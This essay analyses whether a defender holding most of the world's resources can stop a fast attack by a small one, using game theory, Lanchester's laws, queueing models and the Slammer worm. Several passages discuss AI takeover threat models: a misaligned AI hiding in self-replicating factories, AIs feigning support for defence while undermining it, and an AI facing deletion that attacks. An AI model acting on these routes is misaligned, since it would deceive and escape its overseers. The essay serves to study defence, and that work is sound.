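In equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing its spending alone, each spends 0.25. Each then has 0.25 of the first galaxy and half of the second, or 0.75 in total. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy without a race, each would have had 1, so the race used up a quarter of the two galaxies.

Other participants doubted that the waste would be so large. A small fraction of a galaxy's resources may be enough to send probes at very nearly the speed of light, and using more to go faster would gain almost nothing. Wei Dai replied that a player could instead send more ships, including warships. They did not settle the question, and the main respondent admitted to not having looked into it seriously. Colonising galaxies takes millions of years, so the answer has little bearing on an attack that lasts an hour. The point about war is more relevant, because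 a first strike that destroys most of what it hits is far from zero-sum.

Joe Carlsmith, in a talk about competition after AI has replaced human labour, raises a related worry about "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake. He argues that good values may be unable to compete with them even after people have solved the technical problem of alignment. The main respondent in Wei Dai's thread thought strongly locust-like values were fairly unlikely, and therefore expected the parties to negotiate easily. But easy negotiation doesn't restore the symmetry, because the more cautious player in the button game loses even when the players reach an efficient outcome without anybody taking a risk.

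## The view that preparation before the attack decides

If an attack is over before anybody can react, the defender can use only what was already working when it began. The tanks a steel mill could have made by the next year don't help, and neither does money in the bank. On this view the 99% can still win, but it must turn its resources into defences beforehand, and its size helps only by letting it build more of them.

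### What a defender can do beforehand

Standing defence, such as a patched computer, works equally well at any hour. But the defender doesn't know which target the attacker will choose, so it has to protect every likely one and maintain that protection through years without an attack.

A defender can keep a reserve that survives the strike and is used afterward, such as offline backups, food stores or hidden nuclear forces. Nuclear forces need to be hidden because, as *AI and ISR* points out, a country's warheads don't protect it if an enemy can destroy them all in one opening move. Keeping a reserve means buying many things twice and leaving one copy idle. The defender can only use it to rebuild or retaliate, so food stores are no use if the first strike kills everybody.

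Prevention means stopping attackers before they are ready, for example by arresting a bomb-maker or limiting who can buy the most powerful computer chips. It may need less equipment than protecting every building in a country, but it subjects the public to surveillance and false accusations, and its rules forbid or delay some useful research.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses a similar division. A catastrophe has to get past prevention, then response (stopping it before it reaches a global scale), then resilience (people's ability to survive it). According to *Defense in depth*, a short reference entry, if the probabilities of getting past each layer multiply, halving any one of them halves the total risk. Suppose 10% of threats get past prevention, half of those get past response, and a fifth of those would kill everyone. The total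 risk is then 1%. If attacks become too fast for any response, the risk doubles to 2%, and the defender has to halve one of the other two numbers to return it to 1%.

### Why good AIs might not stop a bad one

A side with more AIs than its attacker might seem well placed to make these preparations. *Success without dignity* considers it plausible that aligning AIs of roughly human level will be cheap and easy, in which case aligned AIs could greatly outnumber misaligned ones. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-behaved AIs could still fail in many scenarios. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

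The offence-defence balance may favour the attacker. People may also not trust the good AIs enough to let them act. Suppose a bank's AI detects an attack coming through a hospital's computers and asks to shut them down. The attacking AI doesn't need permission to act, but the hospital will want to know whether the bank's AI is right, and whether the bank's AI is itself the attacker. This caution is reasonable, because a trustworthy AI asking for more power looks much like an untrustworthy one doing so.

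Byrnes also mentions limited resources and the need to prevent bad AIs from arising. He thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems.

The law restricts the defender further. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that a defensive AI which obeys its owners must also obey the law, because the owners are liable for what it does. They consider five legal forms it could take:

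- A private security company can protect its clients' servers but has few legal options outside them.
- A police force can act only on its own territory, and only once somebody has broken a law.
- An army can act abroad, but may start a war by doing so.
- A secret service can work outside the local law, with a similar risk if somebody discovers it.
- An AI that runs a state, or closely advises its leader, can do whatever the constitution allows, but might need a democratic mandate of its own.

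The restriction on the police matters most for a fast attack. If the attacker can make all its preparations lawfully, its first crime is the attack itself, and the police can lawfully respond only when it is too late. Barten and Martin note that a lawful defender may also have advantages, such as money, staff, credibility and help from the authorities. Most of these help more in a long conflict than a short one.

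### The drastic remedies

Byrnes concludes that the only feasible path may involve extreme measures: forcibly preventing anybody from building AGI, handing the defence to friendly AIs that are not "corrigible" (people can't correct them or switch them off), or building a massive defence system against all AGIs after an AI catastrophe.

He thinks people are unlikely to do any of this. Safe and sufficiently powerful AIs are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use them aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could end in disaster. The second remedy seems especially dangerous, because if the designers make a mistake, they will have built the kind of AI they wanted to stop. The third works only if enough people and factories survive the catastrophe to build anything.

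*Pivotal act intentions* objects to the first remedy when a single AI company plans to carry it out. It predicts that a team that intends to shut down all its rivals will be hard to manage. If the team ever gets the technology to do so, it will feel pressure to act before its competitors can shut it down or defend themselves, and may do something rash. This is the same pressure that makes both cowboys want to draw first. These claims are predictions about how people behave, not findings.

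*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that a defender has to rely on a pre-emptive strike only if it can't realistically defend itself. If defence is easier than attack, building defences makes at least as much sense as striking first.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is more hopeful about defence. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies that are more useful for protecting people than for harming them, without giving more power to a central authority. "D/acc" stands for defensive (also decentralised and democratic) acceleration. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he calls this approach more "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", meaning that he would rely more on standing defences than on prevention.

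*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030, mainly with biological weapons. Buterin objects that in the scenario the leading AI becomes enormously capable while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings. He expects software to favour the defender eventually, because developers with good AI tools will find the flaws before they release the code. Those developers would be in the last row of Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation, where the defender has found every flaw. He admits that in the short term an attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many.

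Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already has a powerful position, though he doesn't expect people to win such a war cleanly. Suppose an AI expects to get 60 units out of 100 if it stays peaceful, 100 if it attacks successfully and nothing if the attack fails. It should attack only if it puts its chance of success above 60%, so a defence that works half the time is enough to deter it. But an attacker that expects only 1 unit from peace should attack if it puts that chance above 1%, so deterrence is weaker against a small attacker. An AI that expects its makers to delete it has even less to lose, and Barten and Martin think it might attack even with a small chance of success.

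Buterin's argument also has three preconditions. The attacker must not control all the authorities who run physical security, be able to disable all their defences at once by hacking, or control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that anybody would be left to build the defences. In his scenario, the best AIs are all misaligned, and the company that owns them trusts them. The AIs could make a show of funding defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that the company could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. A great idea missing from the AI's list would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo thought a few worried employees would never persuade the rest that an omission proved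 anything, but he accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI.

Nobody in this exchange disputes that filters and sound software would help, but the participants disagree about who would be in charge of the preparations. A standing defence gives little protection if the future attacker designed it, and the hidden attacker in the first-strike argument might be able to do that.

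They also disagree about how far behind a defender can afford to be. Kokotajlo fears that friendly AIs six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson thinks six months is probably fine, because physical infrastructure takes years to build. *The polarity problem* models this kind of race with three quantities: the time the attacker needs to develop an attack, the time the defender needs to develop a defence, and the defender's lag. In the simplest case, the defence is ready in time if

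lag + time to develop the defence < time to develop the attack.

If the attack takes 36 months to develop and the defence takes 24, a defender that starts six months late finishes six months before the attack is ready. If AI makes both sides four times as fast, the attack takes 9 months and the defence 6, and a defender that starts six months late finishes three months after the attack is ready. So Davidson's argument works as long as construction stays slow, but speeding up both sides equally hurts the one that started later.

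Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, doubts that people prepare in time. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI, though this is only one example. Buterin agrees that many of his own countermeasures are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he argues that the scenario assumes a much more capable world.

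In *d/acc* he suggests a way to gain time if the danger turns out to be close. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if three international bodies all sign an approval every week. By withholding their signatures, they could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He calls this a stopgap, since whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

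### The attacker's dilemma

While preparing an attack, the attacker has to recruit, buy, build and test without anybody noticing, and the defender may need to notice only once. This may reverse the common saying in security that the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Richard Bejtlich, who writes about computer security, called this the intruder's dilemma in 2009, and noted that a bigger incident is more likely to attract attention. In the general version, the *attacker's dilemma*, an attacker needs large preparations to win, but large preparations are more likely to be noticed.

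Suppose each step of the preparations has a 5% chance of alerting the defender. An attack that needs 10 steps stays secret 60% of the time, and one that needs 50 steps only 8% of the time. So even a defender who is unlikely to notice any given step will usually discover a big enough plot. This assumes that each step gives the defender a separate chance to notice something. An attacker that has found an area the defender doesn't monitor, and does everything there, may be as safe after 50 steps as after one. Human conspirators also risk being exposed by their accomplices, a risk that an AI working with copies of itself may not face.

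Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects a capable AI to get around the problem by hiding. It could set up self-replicating factories, underground if necessary, and use them to improve itself until it had a weapon that worked. Such an attacker could start small but would have to grow. Suppose it begins with $1 million of equipment and doubles it every month. It needs about 20 doublings to reach $1 trillion, roughly 1% of a year's world output. If the defender notices it at $8 billion, seven doublings remain, which gives the defender seven months to react, or one week if the equipment doubles every day.

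Because of the attacker's dilemma, the defender gets a warning before the strike. This helps a great deal, but only if the defender believes the warning and has the means to act on it.

### Rare attacks and wrong guesses

Permanent readiness is expensive, and in most years the money appears wasted. A perfect defence is worth at most the yearly chance of an attack multiplied by the loss it would cause. If the loss is a year's world output, about $100 trillion, the defence is worth up to $100 billion a year at a chance of 1 in 1,000, and up to $1 billion at 1 in 100,000. For an attack that has never happened, nobody knows the chance to within a factor of 100, so this calculation can justify a wide range of budgets.

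Buterin replies that people have other reasons to buy many defensive technologies. Solar panels and batteries provide cheap power in normal times as well as backup power when the grid fails. But many other defences benefit everybody and have no obvious business model, so he has worked on ways of funding them. He also suggests that if an AI hijacks equipment for a catastrophic attack, the equipment's owners should be liable for the damage. A company with a badly protected data centre would then have a reason to secure it before an attack. Such a liability rule is particularly well suited to attacks that capture resources.

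A defender with a large budget still has to guess what to spend it on. Under what Barten and Martin call the single domain theorem, the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. This follows from the meaning of "sufficient", but it's easy to forget when counting layers of defence. If the attacker can try five such domains, and the defence in each is 98% reliable and fails independently, all five hold only about 90% of the time. Barten and Martin judge that biology strongly favours the attacker today and that cyber conflict does so moderately, though they call these assessments speculative.

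The attacker can also choose its weapon after the defender has spent its money. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that if people build good defences against one weapon, a superintelligent attacker will pick another. General resilience reduces the need to guess which weapon the attacker will use, but doesn't remove it. *No Place to Hide?* (2026), a study of which places could best withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, large cyberattacks and other catastrophes, finds no place resilient to all of them. Australia does best across the range, but even it depends on continued trade. Isolation and self-sufficiency are among the most common sources of resilience, but the study finds that many such factors conflict with one another.

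### When prevention looks like an attack

To prevent an attack, defenders have to guess about the attacker but not about the weapon. Kokotajlo argues in this way against relying on armour. He says societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible, and he thinks it matters most that the world's most powerful AIs are aligned.

Police can do this because they are much stronger than the murderer and most people accept their authority. The great powers have no such police force above them. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the resulting security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety can look to another like preparations for an attack. The dilemma is milder when defensive equipment looks different from offensive equipment. Air filters can't be used to invade a country, but a team that can disable every foreign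 data centre looks the same whether it plans to prevent a war or start one.

The preventer also has to act early, when the evidence is weakest. If it waits until the rival's intentions are clear, the rival may be ready, but an earlier raid may destroy something harmless. The rival will regard the raid as a first strike whatever the reason for it. A rival that expects such a raid has a reason to attack sooner.

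Buterin's weekly signatures avoid part of this problem, because the pause would stop everybody's industrial AI hardware at once, and exempting one country's army would be difficult. He prefers this approach to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race ahead and then force China to accept limits. But rivals would have to agree to put the chips in their own machines before an emergency, and each would need to be confident that the others weren't keeping a few warehouses of unmodified hardware.

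## How much reaction time a larger share buys

How much a defender has to prepare in advance depends on how much time its size gives it to react once an attack begins. In a very simple model, that time ranges from several days to none, depending on how the attack spreads.

Suppose a defender has 99 identical units and an attacker has 1. A unit could be a tank, a data centre or a billion dollars. Until its response is ready, the defender does nothing and the attacker's unit is unaffected. The defender loses permanently once it is no stronger than the attacker. Real conflicts are much more complicated, but this model shows how size alone affects harm time.

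### Three shapes of attack

Suppose the defender has 99 units, the attacker has one, and the attacker destroys one unit per hour. After 98 hours the two sides are equal, so the defender has just over four days to detect the attack, decide what to do and do it. With 198 units it would have 197 hours, so in this case the time available grows almost in proportion to the defender's size. Even if the defender with 99 units does nothing for the first day, it still has 75 units against the attacker's one.

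Now suppose the attack spreads by doubling, as a computer worm or an epidemic can. It starts in one of the defender's units, then reaches 2, 4, 8 and so on. The number of doublings it needs to reach all 99 is

log₂(99) ≈ 6.6.

If the doubling time is an hour, the harm time for a defender with 99 units is 6.6 hours. Doubling the defender's size to 198 units adds just one hour. To hold out for 24 hours by size alone, it would need 2²⁴ units, or nearly 17 million. With 99 units, it could get the same 24 hours by slowing the attack to one doubling every 3.6 hours.

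The third possibility is that the attack strikes everything at once. The defender then has no time to react, whether it has 99 units or 9,900. Size helps only by leaving more units that survive. The defender stays ahead if more than about 1% of its 99 units survive and can still act, or more than about 0.5% if it has 198.

| Attack | Harm time with 99 units | Harm time with 198 units |
|---|---|---|
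| Destroys one unit per hour | 98 hours | 197 hours |
| Doubles every hour | 6.6 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Strikes everything at once | 0 | 0 |

An attacker that captures units needs only 49 of the 99 to draw level, which takes 49 hours at one unit per hour, or 5.6 hours if the attack doubles every hour. Attacks can also combine these shapes. A program might spread quietly for a month and then disable every machine in the same second. The defender then has a month to react, but only if it notices the spread.

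Perfect doubling is a worst case of its kind, because every infected unit has to find a fresh victim every time. If the units choose their targets at random, more and more of them pick one that the attack has already reached. Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser (2020), in *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph*, analyse this process for rumours. In each round, everybody who knows the rumour tells one other person chosen at random. The average number of rounds before all n people know it is about

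log₂(n) + ln(n) + 1.18,

where ln is the natural logarithm. That comes to 12.4 rounds for 99 people and 14.1 for 198. Random spread therefore takes almost twice as long as perfect doubling, but making the group twice as large still adds less than two rounds. Many of the extra rounds go on finding the last few people. By the formula that Daknama and colleagues use for average growth, the rumour has reached roughly 60 of the 99 after seven rounds. A defender that managed to stop a random attack at that point would still have nearly 40 units.

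A warning can spread in the same way. Suppose it travels as fast as the attack, and any unit it reaches first is safe. If the attack is already in eight units when the first unit starts to warn others, attacking units outnumber warning units eight to one, and on average this ratio stays the same as both grow. The attack ends up with about 88 of the 99 units. The defender does much better if it can broadcast the warning to every unit at once, provided the attack hasn't disabled the broadcasting system.

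### Resources that take time to mobilise

So far, all 99 units have been ready to fight as soon as they were ordered to. Suppose instead that they become usable evenly over 30 days, as reservists report for duty and factories change what they make. That is 3.3 units a day, or one every 7.3 hours. A fully ready attacker with a single unit therefore has more usable units than the defender for about the first 7 hours. After a day the defender has 3.3 usable units, and after a week it has 23.

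If the attack is slow, the defender is ahead long before it has finished mobilising, which is fairly reassuring. But an attack that doubles every hour reaches all 99 units after 6.6 hours, before the first of them is ready. Even an attacker that destroys only one unit per hour can win if it can tell which units are ready, because it destroys them faster than they come into service.

A larger total doesn't necessarily shorten the dangerous period. A defender that mobilises 198 units over 30 days is outnumbered for only 3.6 hours, but if the extra units stretch the mobilisation to 60 days, the period is 7.3 hours again. Keeping two of the 99 units ready at all times would take fewer resources, about 2% of what the defender has, and the attacker would never outnumber the usable units. A sensible attacker would target those two units first, so they would have to be hard to find or destroy.

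### Lanchester's laws

Soldiers usually shoot back, which the model has ignored. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out equations for battles in which both sides do. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains them with R red units and G green ones. If each green unit destroys g red units per hour, and each red unit destroys r green ones, the two forces shrink at the rates

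dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

It follows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle, and the side with the larger term wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which is Lanchester's *square law*. In MacKay's example, the reds have twice as many units, but each green unit is three times as effective as a red one. The reds win because 2² is more than 3.

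These equations describe the attacker that destroys one unit per hour if the defender's effectiveness is set to zero, since the defender isn't shooting yet. Once the 99 units start to shoot, they destroy the attacker in about 36 seconds and lose almost nothing, assuming each is as effective as the attacker's. The defender thus has 98 hours to arrange well under a minute of fighting (a little longer if it has already lost many units). Against this kind of attack, the larger side should win easily.

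Under Lanchester's *linear law*, strength is effectiveness times numbers, not numbers squared. It applies to hand-to-hand fighting, in which most of a large army must wait behind the front rank. It also applies to unaimed fire, such as shelling a wood where the enemy is hiding, because a shell is more likely to hit a soldier when the wood is full of them. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) treats these as two separate linear laws, one for ancient combat and one for indirect fire.

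As *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out, a slightly larger army can make up for poor soldiers under the square law, but not under the linear law. To match the enemy, an army whose soldiers are half as effective needs 41% more of them under the square law and 100% more under the linear law. The 1% attacker has one unit against the defender's 99. To match them, that unit must be 9,801 times as effective as each defending unit under the square law, but only 99 times as effective under the linear law.

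The attacker would therefore prefer to fight under the linear law. It can try to arrange this by hiding, so that the defender has to search or shoot at random, or by fighting the defender's units a few at a time. In MacKay's example, the greens lose to the whole red army, but if they can fight its two halves one after the other, they win with 58% of their own force left. In general, an army that arrives in N equal parts, one at a time, has only 1/N of its full fighting strength. If the 99 units join the battle singly as they mobilise, their strength falls from 9,801 to 99, the same as under the linear law. The defender would do better to gather its units first, if the attacker leaves it time.

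MacKay also argues that a small force with far better weapons may face the linear law even when both sides can aim, because the larger side can't use all its units at once while the smaller one can easily find targets. This applies early in a battle, and the smaller side may still lose the later part.

These numbers are not forecasts, because the laws fit real battles such as Kursk and the Ardennes rather poorly, as MacKay reports. One analysis of many battles that he cites implies that strength grows with numbers to the power of about 0.7, in which case the lone unit would have to be only 25 times as effective as each of its opponents. Since the requirement can be 25, 99 or 9,801, a defender can't learn much from it about how safe it is. The basic equations also leave out reinforcements, so they describe only what happens once forces have met, not whether the larger one arrives in time.

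### When both sides speed up

People often worry that faster technology will leave defenders no time to react. If it speeds up every step on both sides equally, it can't turn a response that was in time into one that is too late. Suppose everything becomes k times as fast. The new margin is

harm time/k − response time/k = old margin/k,

which is positive whenever the old margin was. In the opening example, doubling the speed of both sides cuts the harm time to 30 minutes and the response time to 27.5, so the defender still has half of its 5-minute margin.

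The smaller margin leaves less room for accidental delays that stay the same length when everything else speeds up. If an engineer loses three minutes looking for a password, the defender in the original example still responds in time, but the one in the faster example is half a minute late.

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, find something similar for software. They treat the open flaws in a system, its "attack surface", as a queue. New flaws join the queue, and each leaves when the defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In their example, 5 flaws arrive per unit of time, the defender can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit flaws at a rate proportional to the length of the queue. They then suppose AI makes things four times as fast.

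| Case | Average attack surface | Exploits per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42.48% | 2.06 |
| Both sides four times as fast | 42.48% | 8.24 |
| Only attackers four times as fast | 80.54% | 13.23 |

The percentages are relative to a reference size. Flaws arrive four times as fast in both AI cases, so the defender in the last row faces both more flaws and faster attackers but still patches only 2.5.

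When both sides speed up, the long-run distribution of the attack surface doesn't change. The defender wins the same share of races to flaws, but there are four times as many races per month, so it also loses four times as many. (The paper's introduction claims that exploits can rise more than proportionally, but in the example they rise exactly fourfold.) If people still need a week to clean up after a break-in, a defender that used to keep up with the repairs may fall behind.

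The illustration assumes a single piece of software, a fixed rate of patching, and "memoryless" (exponential) timing, in which a flaw's age doesn't affect how much longer its patch will take. But Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long delays are much more common than memoryless timing would imply.

The exact figures are also inconsistent. If 5 flaws arrive and the defender patches at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5 in the long run, not 2.06. The stated rates give a long-run average queue of 100 flaws both without AI and when both sides speed up, and 175 when only attackers do. This is the same pattern as in the reported figures, so the conclusion still seems sound.

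In another of their examples, 100 flaws arrive per unit of time. A defender that can patch 100 suffers 6.79 exploits, and one that can patch 200 suffers only 0.29. These figures are also illustrative, but they suggest that doubling a defender's resources can greatly reduce exploits if the extra people are already at work. Doubling them after a worm has started to spread would give the defender at most one more doubling time.

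Making both sides faster is different from making both sides larger, which Garfinkel and Dafoe found helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A tool that finds flaws twice as fast also finds twice as many in a month, so it could fit either description, but the two models make different assumptions about new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds any during the search, so the defender eventually runs out of flaws to find. In the queueing model, new flaws arrive faster too, and the defender never catches up. Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on whether AI speeds up the writing of bad code as much as it speeds up the search for flaws in it.

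### One slow step

The equal speed-up condition fails if even one step stays slow. Suppose that in the opening example a human committee still needs 30 minutes to make the decision, while everything else on both sides gets faster.

| Speed of everything except the decision | Harm time (minutes) | Detection | Decision | Action | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 10 | 30 | 15 | +5 |
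| 2 times as fast | 30 | 5 | 30 | 7.5 | −12.5 |
| 4 times as fast | 15 | 2.5 | 30 | 3.75 | −21.25 |
| 10 times as fast | 6 | 1 | 30 | 1.5 | −26.5 |

Doubling every speed except that of the decision changes the margin from plus 5 minutes to minus 12.5, so the defender loses even though its machines have sped up as much as the attacker's. A speed-up of about 17% uses up the whole margin. Once everything else is more than twice as fast, the decision alone takes longer than the attack, and the defender would lose even with instant detection and action.

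Having 99% of the world's resources does little to speed up a committee's decision, because more sensors and repair crews don't shorten the time it takes to decide, and more members would probably lengthen it.

A slow decision is even more harmful if the attack spreads by doubling. An attack that doubles every 10 minutes grows eightfold during a 30-minute meeting. Halving the doubling time squares the growth during any fixed delay, so an attack that doubles every 5 minutes grows 64-fold in the same meeting.

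The table assumes that the attacker has no slow step of its own. If each stage of the attack also has to wait for a meeting, faster machines won't shorten harm time proportionally.

### What the models leave out

Neither side adapts in these models, since both follow a fixed plan until one has lost. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) adds decision-making to Lanchester's square law. Each commander repeats a cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and a side destroys its enemy faster while it is ahead in the cycle.

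In Ahern and colleagues' first example, both sides have 2,100 units with equally good weapons, but Red's commanders decide about 10% faster on average. In one run, neither side can hold a lead in the cycle, but Red gets slightly ahead at the start and wins the battle because of the early damage it does. When the two sides aim for different leads, Blue can win. In another version, losses make commanders concentrate harder on staying ahead of the enemy. In one run of that version, Red's commanders fall out of step with each other, and Red's effectiveness collapses. The two sides are also organised differently, so speed isn't the only difference that affects the results. The model assumes that being ahead in the cycle helps, so its results can't be evidence that it does.

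Adaptation can also help a defender that has no more resources than before. In a simulation based on their records of real flaws, Yun and colleagues let a learning program choose when to spend a fixed patching budget. The program cut the average backlog from about 268 flaws to 147. The simulation has no attackers, so it shows only that the defender can clear its backlog more efficiently.

Another omission is correlated failure. Suppose an attack hits all 99 of the defender's units at once, and each has a 5% chance of surviving. If the units fail independently, there is about a 96% chance that at least two survive, which keeps the defender ahead. If they all run the same software and survive or fail together, that chance is 5%, even though the average number of survivors is about five in both cases. A defender with 99 copies of the same system therefore has much less protection than its size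 suggests.

The models also treat the defender as one party, although the 99% in the original question is everyone in the world except the attacker. If 99 owners each guard only their own unit, the attacker never faces more than one unit at a time, and its opponents' combined strength doesn't matter. A single army can also be forced to divide its strength. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe how the Allies misled Germany about where they would land in 1944, so that it had to spread its troops over many plausible beaches. According to an old rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. If the defender spreads 99 units evenly over 300 places, an attacker with one unit has that advantage at every one of them.

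A group of many parties may also take longer to decide. Suppose 99 governments must all approve a response, and their approval times are independent and exponentially distributed, with a mean of one day. The last approval arrives after 5.2 days on average, or 5.9 days with 198 governments. If the attack doubles every day, the larger group gains one day of harm time but loses 0.7 days waiting for the last approval. If a simple majority is enough, a group of either size needs only about 0.7 days to decide.

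## Self-spreading computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Worms are the closest real case to the simple model's attack, which doubles every hour, but the fastest worms have doubled in seconds.

### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread among machines running Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed its growth in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) by monitoring unused parts of the internet, which the worm also contacted because it picked addresses at random. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Within 10 minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines.

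The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, the source of the usual figure of 75,000. The count is a minimum, because errors in the worm's code kept some infected machines from contacting the monitored addresses. Code Red, a worm from July 2001, had infected more machines (about 359,000), but its doubling time was 37 minutes.

Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, but Slammer sent out copies of itself without waiting, so only the speed of the network connection limited it. In the early phase, the average infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses per second. Roughly one internet address in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so each infected machine found a new victim about every 14 seconds. Since the victims then started searching too, the number of infected machines should have doubled about every 10 seconds, which is close to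 the measured doubling time.

At 8.5 seconds per doubling, going from one machine to 75,000 should take 2.3 minutes, but Slammer took up to four times as long to reach 90% of its victims. The main cause was congestion. After about three minutes, the infected machines were sending more than 55 million probes per second, and large parts of the network couldn't carry any more, so new copies of the worm had to compete with old ones for the same connections. Only a small part of the delay came from trying machines that were already infected. The standard model of an epidemic with random contacts includes this effect, and with the same initial doubling time it gives 90% infection after about 2.7 minutes.

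Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick by ordinary standards, but by then the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine and the blocking did nothing to limit its spread. The response margin for preventing infection was about minus 50 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) points out that conditions were unusually good for defenders, because Slammer was easy to recognise and used a network port that few important services needed. If it had used the port that carries web pages, blocking that port might have done more damage than the worm.

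Infecting a computer doesn't necessarily do irreversible harm. Slammer contained no destructive code and caused trouble mainly by flooding networks. Airlines cancelled flights, and failures hit some of Bank of America's cash machines and data-entry terminals at the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington. A speaker quoted by IT World Canada pointed out that an administrator could remove the worm by restarting the database server and closing the security hole. Responding within an hour was therefore still useful, though it would have been much less so if the worm had erased every disk in the tenth minute.

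Moore and colleagues also describe a quieter worm, which would stop searching once it had infected everything, and wait. People might then need hours or days just to discover the attack, and might never identify many of the infected machines.

### Forecasts of faster worms

The year before Slammer, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) warned in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that attackers could rapidly gain control of vast numbers of machines. In a column written soon after Slammer, Bradner (2003) recalled that readers had been somewhat sceptical that this might take as little as 15 minutes, and thought that events had more than vindicated the researchers.

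They also forecast that a more carefully prepared worm could infect all vulnerable machines in tens of seconds. In 2004, with Moore as a co-author, they concluded that this estimate was too slow. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes their summary, which put the earlier estimate for a million machines at under 30 seconds and reported that the new simulation infected 95% of them in 510 milliseconds.

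The simulation used measured internet delays, but it is still a forecast. It also assumes an attacker who has prepared extensively, and the defender might notice the preparations.

Human defenders, who take an hour to respond, are too late whether the attack takes ten minutes or half a second, but the difference matters a lot for an automatic defence. A system that detects and blocks a worm in one minute might have protected most of Slammer's victims, while it would protect almost none from the half-second worm. Even an instant alarm would have trouble getting ahead of that worm, because a signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world by cable, so only defences already in place would help much.

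### How fast a quarantine has to be

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) uses simulations to work out what it would take to contain a worm that is already spreading. The simulations are based on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine trying 10 random addresses per second. The defence reacts after a fixed delay, which includes detecting the worm, telling everyone and starting to block it. It counts as fully successful if, with 95% certainty, no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines are infected after 24 hours.

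The study compares two ways of blocking. Address blocking drops all traffic from machines on a list of infected ones. Content filtering drops any message that contains the worm's recognisable code, whichever machine sends it.

Address blocking works only if the delay is under 20 minutes, while content filtering can take up to two hours because a single filter stops every copy of the worm. An address blocklist needs a new entry for each infected machine. With these settings, an infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to find its next victim. If the defence blocks it sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak dies out. With a delay of 30 minutes, each machine infects about one and a half others before the defence blocks it, so the outbreak keeps growing.

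Content filtering depends on recognising the worm. If a worm changed its code with every copy, each infected machine would need its own filter, and content filtering would work no better than address blocking.

If the worm tries addresses ten times as fast, the defence has to react within 3 minutes with address blocking, or 18 minutes with filtering, to limit infections to 10%. If the worm is a hundred times as fast, filtering has to start within 2 minutes. Infections then double about every 8 seconds, almost exactly as fast as Slammer's did, so filters would have had to be running everywhere about two minutes after Slammer appeared.

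Chance also affects how fast a worm spreads. When nothing stopped the simulated worm, it had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines after four hours on average, but in about one run in twenty it had infected more than 80%. A worm that happens to find a few victims early stays ahead of the average. Moore and colleagues therefore argue that a defence designed for the average outbreak would regularly fail.

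All these delays rest on the assumption that every machine on the internet takes part in the defence and receives the warning at the same moment. The study then drops this assumption and puts content filters only in certain places, again with a two-hour delay and the original, slower worm.

| Who runs the filters | Paths between vulnerable machines covered | Infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
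| 75% of customer networks | 75% | more than 25% |
| 20 largest internet providers | 95% | less than half |
| 40 largest internet providers | 98% | less than 5% |

A filter on a customer's network checks only the traffic that enters or leaves that network. A large provider also carries traffic between other people's networks, so it can stop the worm on the way. Filtering by forty large providers therefore contains the worm better than filtering by thousands of customers.

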